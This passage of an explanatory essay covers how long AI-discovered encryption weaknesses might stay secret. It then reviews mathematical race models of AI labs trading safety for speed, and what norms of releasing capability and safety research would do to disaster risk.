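Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to about seven months after the joint statement. With *T* = 7, the chance that the secret lasts until then is:

| Average wait for each group | One group looking | Four groups looking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31% | 1% |
| 12 months | 56% | 10% |
| 36 months | 82% | 46% |

These waits are invented, and the assumptions behind them are wrong in important ways. Groups that use similar models may succeed or fail together, which makes the waits for four groups too short. The chance of success will also rise as models improve, which makes all the waits too long over longer periods. Theft would shorten the wait further. The group that finds the weakness may also be another careful lab that keeps it secret, in which case the only harm is that one more organisation has a secret to guard.

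Safeguards on commercial models delay people who would otherwise have used Claude or ChatGPT, but they don't affect a foreign lab with its own model. Epoch AI's figures suggest that downloadable models tend to reach the same level after some months. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the search without a company watching.

Seven months would be enough for the two companies and perhaps for the largest web services, but not for most hospitals, payment terminals or national identity cards. No delay is long enough to protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded. Someone who recorded messages in 2026 can keep them until the method becomes known, and switching to new encryption in 2027 doesn't protect those copies.

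The companies could promise to publish the withheld methods once most traffic has moved to the new standards, or sooner if another group publishes or attackers start using the weakness. Cryptographers would then know that they could eventually check the work, and the NSA would find it harder to keep a weakness secret for its own code-breaking. A fixed deadline like those for software bugs would work poorly here, because there is no single vendor to put under pressure and the slowest users would suffer first.

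## What race models predict if every lab releases its work

So far AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the encryption weaknesses. Mathematical models of technology races, in which developers can go faster by being less careful, can help predict what a rule for the whole industry might do.

If every lab in a race like this released its work, labs would know more about how advanced their rivals are, and leads would shrink because followers could copy the leaders' methods. If labs released their safety methods too, being careful would slow each of them down less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lists similar factors in its review of race models. One of these changes can make the race more dangerous while another makes it safer, so it matters which one people have in mind when they argue about openness.

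### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

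A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − E, where E is the enmity between them. At E = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at E = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2 and maximum enmity. At first each knows only its own capability and that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. In equilibrium each team chooses a safety level of half its capability, because a stronger team is more likely to win anyway and so can take more care. The stronger team chooses 0.8 and the weaker one 0.6. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6, so the stronger team wins, and its safety level leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

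When both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team can beat a stronger one that stays at 0.8 by dropping its own safety to just under 0.4. It gets nothing from losing, so it will. The stronger team then has to cut its safety in response, and the cuts continue until the weaker team's safety reaches zero. At that point the weaker team scores 1.2, and the stronger one can match it only by lowering its safety to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%.

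When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's level of safety is

Δ / E,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.4, the lead would have been 1.2 and the stronger team could have taken every precaution. Learning the capabilities would then have cut the chance of disaster from 20% to zero. Teams that discover they are close become more reckless, and teams that discover they are far apart relax.

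The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of teams:

| Capabilities lie between | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 and 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally increases the danger, and the first two rows support that conclusion. The third row shows an exception they acknowledge. When capabilities differ little and enmity is moderate, it can be safer for teams to know where their rivals stand.

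In the safest column, teams don't know even their own capability, so they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. In 2013 the paper said this was close to the real situation in AI research, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. It poorly describes a lab that can predict a model's performance before training it, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4.

### When luck also decides the winner

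In this first model the slightest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with a probability:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m · (k_A − k_B))).

Here k is a team's score, its capability minus its safety, and m measures how strongly that score affects who wins. If m is 0, each team is equally likely to win. As m grows, the result approaches the earlier model, in which the team with the higher score always wins.

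Luck makes cutting corners less attractive. If two teams are level and one gives up 0.1 of its safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, and to 88% when m is 20. Few developers would accept an extra ten percentage points of disaster risk for a five-point gain. For two equally capable teams with maximum enmity, the equilibrium level of safety is 2/m, again capped at 1. They therefore take every precaution when m is 2 or less, even though they know they are level, but their safety falls to 0.2 when m is 10.

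The effect of public knowledge therefore depends on m. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. When m is 6, a competitor with a net lead of 0.4 wins about 92% of the time.

As luck matters more, private knowledge eventually becomes more dangerous than public knowledge. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close races, and close rivals quickly become more careful as luck starts to matter. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak teams that cut corners without knowing how far behind they are, and a little luck changes their behaviour much less.

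Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing how few it had. But Sputnik was a real demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

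The examples make the mechanism plausible, but nobody has measured m for any of these races. The paper also attributes the secrecy about nuclear fission to growing certainty that a bomb would work, but the war explains it at least as well.

It isn't obvious how decisive the AI race is. Large training runs have become more predictable, which suggests a more decisive race (a high m), but a new method such as DeepSeek's can quickly bring a follower level with the leader, which suggests a lower m. Either way, labs might learn less about each other's capabilities from a release norm than the race models assume. Labs already publish test scores and sell access to their AI models, so rivals can measure most of their capabilities. The main exceptions are AI models that a lab uses only internally.

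### What happens when leads shrink

Publishing methods also changes the teams' capabilities. If the weaker team in the example copies enough to raise its capability from 1.2 to 1.4, the lead halves to 0.2. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, explains how a lead over competitors can help a developer make its AI safer. Some safety measures may be impossible to build until the rest of the system is finished. If they take six months, a developer with a three-month lead can't add them without falling behind. Other measures might slow a system down, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept that. If everyone had the same algorithms, leads would depend mainly on computing power and data.

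If very powerful AI is still far off, methods published today will probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway, so publishing them now does little to reduce the final lead. A lab could publish now and stop later. But Bostrom points out that if labs can stop publishing whenever they like, their openness is not a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

Such a promise would be valuable because it could reduce enmity. Developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to rush. In the example, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, so a release norm that halved both would leave the chance of disaster at 60%. It seems optimistic to expect publishing papers to halve enmity. Sharing profits or owning stock in each other, which Bostrom also suggests, would affect enmity more directly.

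Smaller leads aren't always more dangerous, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper, models races between states in which each player learns more about the technology over time. In each round, a player can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The first option is the most likely to cause a disaster.

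In this model, a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on the most powerful version of its system, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it can build an equally powerful system that it understands better, with less risk. So when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the race can be safer if the labs are tied than if one is ahead. When enmity is lower, or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

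Release to everyone could help a frustrated second-placed lab catch up and take fewer risks, but it would also turn some labs with no hope of winning into capable competitors. Stafford and colleagues suspect that adding competitors would increase the danger, because two evenly matched rivals can each hope to win safely only while there are few others.

A leader could instead give a laggard some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a deal, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power. Paying the laggard to stay out of the race wouldn't work as well, because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again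 if the leader cheats.

When the rewards for winning are large, this bargain works only if the gap between the leader and its rivals is neither too small nor too large. It is also hard to combine with release by default, because a leader that publishes everything has nothing left to offer in return for restraint.

### Faster research and weaker rewards

Most of the arguments for release apply whether or not labs are racing. Any number of people can use an algorithm at little extra cost, so in the short run publication lets more people benefit from existing work. Bostrom expected this to be mostly good for society. He also thought openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself.

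The effect on later research is less certain. A lab that has to give away its discoveries can't charge as much for them, so it may invest less. Bostrom distinguishes this from one lab choosing to be open, which doesn't reduce what the other labs expect to earn. He thinks one open lab would probably speed up the field, but a general norm could speed it up or slow it down.

Labs would still have several incentives to do research if they all released their work. Copying takes time, so the inventor would still have a head start. A company may also own something that the discovery makes more valuable. A mining company with difficult ore can profit from a new way of reaching it even if competitors copy the technique. For an AI company, that asset might be computing power or a large customer base. Labs would also duplicate less work, and researchers would still want to show other employers what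 they can do.

Economists have measured how much companies gain from one another's research, though not for AI labs in particular. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used data on American companies to measure two effects. A company gains from research by companies with similar technology, because knowledge spreads, but loses from research by companies that sell similar products, because they take its customers. The gain was larger, and society's return on research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it.

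In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 on nearly 2,000 companies. They used patents to measure how similar two companies' technology was, and sales in each industry to measure how directly the companies competed. The return on additional research was 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the company that did it, so that company got less than a quarter of the total.

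These figures support the idea that spreading knowledge is very valuable. They also show that companies already keep little of that value, so a norm that reduced their share further might discourage investment. However, companies spent more on research when their rivals had done more. When competitors' accumulated research was 10% larger, a company spent about 5.4% more on research relative to its sales. The increase was 12.5% when the larger research effort came from companies with similar technology.

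When Lucking and colleagues used changes in tax credits to separate cause from coincidence, the estimated benefit of similar companies' research to a company's market value fell by two-thirds, although the effects on patents and productivity held up. No company in the data was required to publish, so the study can't show what would happen if they all were. The leading AI labs also use similar technology to sell similar products, so they probably gain a lot from each other's research and lose a lot of business to it. The estimated return to society leaves out any increase in the chance of a disaster.

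Bostrom also worried that a general move towards openness would mainly speed up research other than safety work, because he expected safety research to be fairly open anyway. This is less convincing if labs keep their safety methods secret, because a norm of openness would then release those too. He called openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else.

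### Can sharing safety methods increase the danger?

Sharing safety methods clearly helps in the two-team race. Suppose a new method halves the amount that safety subtracts from a team's score, so that the score is c − s/2. The leader can then be twice as safe with the same lead. If release has also halved its lead to 0.2, its safety rises from 0.2 back to 0.4, and the chance of disaster returns to 60%. Under a norm that covered only capabilities, it would have stayed at 80%.

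The objection is that developers may use a safety improvement to go faster, as a driver with better brakes might. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example where enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and deploying a weaker, better-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both players avoid it. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage. A safety method that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous, because both players would stop avoiding the most powerful version and start deploying it.

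This happens because the method makes people willing to use a more powerful version without making that version safe enough. A much larger improvement, say to 1%, would help even though everyone would then use the most powerful version. The paper suggests that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety method until it makes a large difference.

The argument also fails when developers are already going as fast as they can. A lab that releases its most powerful model whatever the risk can't respond to a safety method by releasing something more powerful. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model, calls this limit the "performance boundary". High enmity has a similar effect, because bitter rivals are more likely to have reached the boundary before the method appears.

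Even below the boundary, total risk rises only under special conditions. In Modeling Cooperation's model, the safety method has to work at every level of performance, and who wins has to depend on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely" in practice. The more realistic concern is that competition cancels some or all of the benefit, so a breakthrough that everyone adopts could leave the world about as safe as before.

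AI labs probably fall on both sides of the boundary. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its possible dangers, so a better safeguard might well have led to an earlier release. A developer that publishes the weights of its best model as soon as training ends has less room to take more risks. If this is right, shared safety methods would do the most good at the least careful labs, provided those labs used them.

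Publishing safety methods may not make the race safer. If a published test finds real flaws but adds two months to each release, a cautious lab might adopt it while a reckless one ignores it. The reckless lab would then be more likely to end up in front. The cautious lab's models would be safer, but the leading lab matters most, and it may not use the test. This problem applies only to precautions that are both slow and optional. RLHF spread to nearly every large developer because it also made chatbots more useful, and a legal requirement could make a slow test spread as well.

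More capability can also lead to more safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can increase how much usefulness a reasonable developer will give up for safety. For example, a developer with a very capable model may not mind losing a tenth of its speed. But Redwood warns that this reasoning describes some developers' decisions well and others' badly, since company politics can matter more than how much usefulness is lost.

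### How well the models fit AI labs

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas allow any number of teams, and adding teams changes the results considerably. With five teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 60% if no team knows any capabilities, and 67% if each team knows its own, whether or not it also knows its rivals'. In this case, what labs know about each other hardly matters. A release norm that let many more labs compete could therefore do more harm than one that only showed existing labs how their capabilities compared.

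Release could also make different labs' systems more alike. Bostrom observed that developers who build on the same published code may all inherit the same flaw. Having many AI systems would then offer less protection, because they could fail in the same way.

The race models mostly describe a race with one finish line, but labs release new AI models several times a year and followers catch up within months. Losing one round therefore matters much less than E = 1 implies, which should make labs more careful. But as with companies A and B earlier, this restraint may fail if one lab thinks its next model will decide who wins.

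Repeated releases also mean that losing teams can cause disasters. In an extension of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each team bears the full burden of its own precautions, but they reduce only part of the danger because the rest comes from its rival's tests. With maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, teams choose half as much safety when the winner and loser contribute equally to the danger as when only the winner contributes, unless they were already taking every precaution.

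Labs have also been more careful than the bleakest results suggest. In a plain-language summary of their model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading labs regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. They explain this by the uncertainty of research, though concern about reputation or a wish to avoid disaster would explain it too. They also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

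In race models, capabilities are usually either secret or public, but the leading labs already learn some of one another's secrets by hiring one another's staff. A release norm might therefore shorten their lead over everyone else by more than it shortens their leads over each other.

The basic models also lack a government that can enforce rules. If a government made both teams in the first example keep their safety at 0.5 or higher, the weaker team could no longer win by abandoning its precautions. The stronger team could then keep its safety at 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 10%. Even if release halved the lead, the chance of disaster would be only 30%.

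The same rule could do harm if it applied only to the leader. With its safety at 0.5, the stronger team would score 1.1, and the weaker team could win by cutting its safety to just below 0.1. The chance of disaster would then be about 90%. This extreme case assumes maximum enmity and no role for luck, but it shows why the effect of a safety rule in one country may depend on what developers elsewhere can copy.

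Governments may also compete. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify as part of their wider rivalry. Enmity could easily be higher between governments than between companies in the same city, and a state that wants to win has little reason to let its companies publish their best methods.

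A government might also take over the leading projects. Bostrom thought labs would make this easier by being open about their capabilities, since officials could see when to step in. Publishing the methods and code would make it harder, because developers in many countries could then build something similar.
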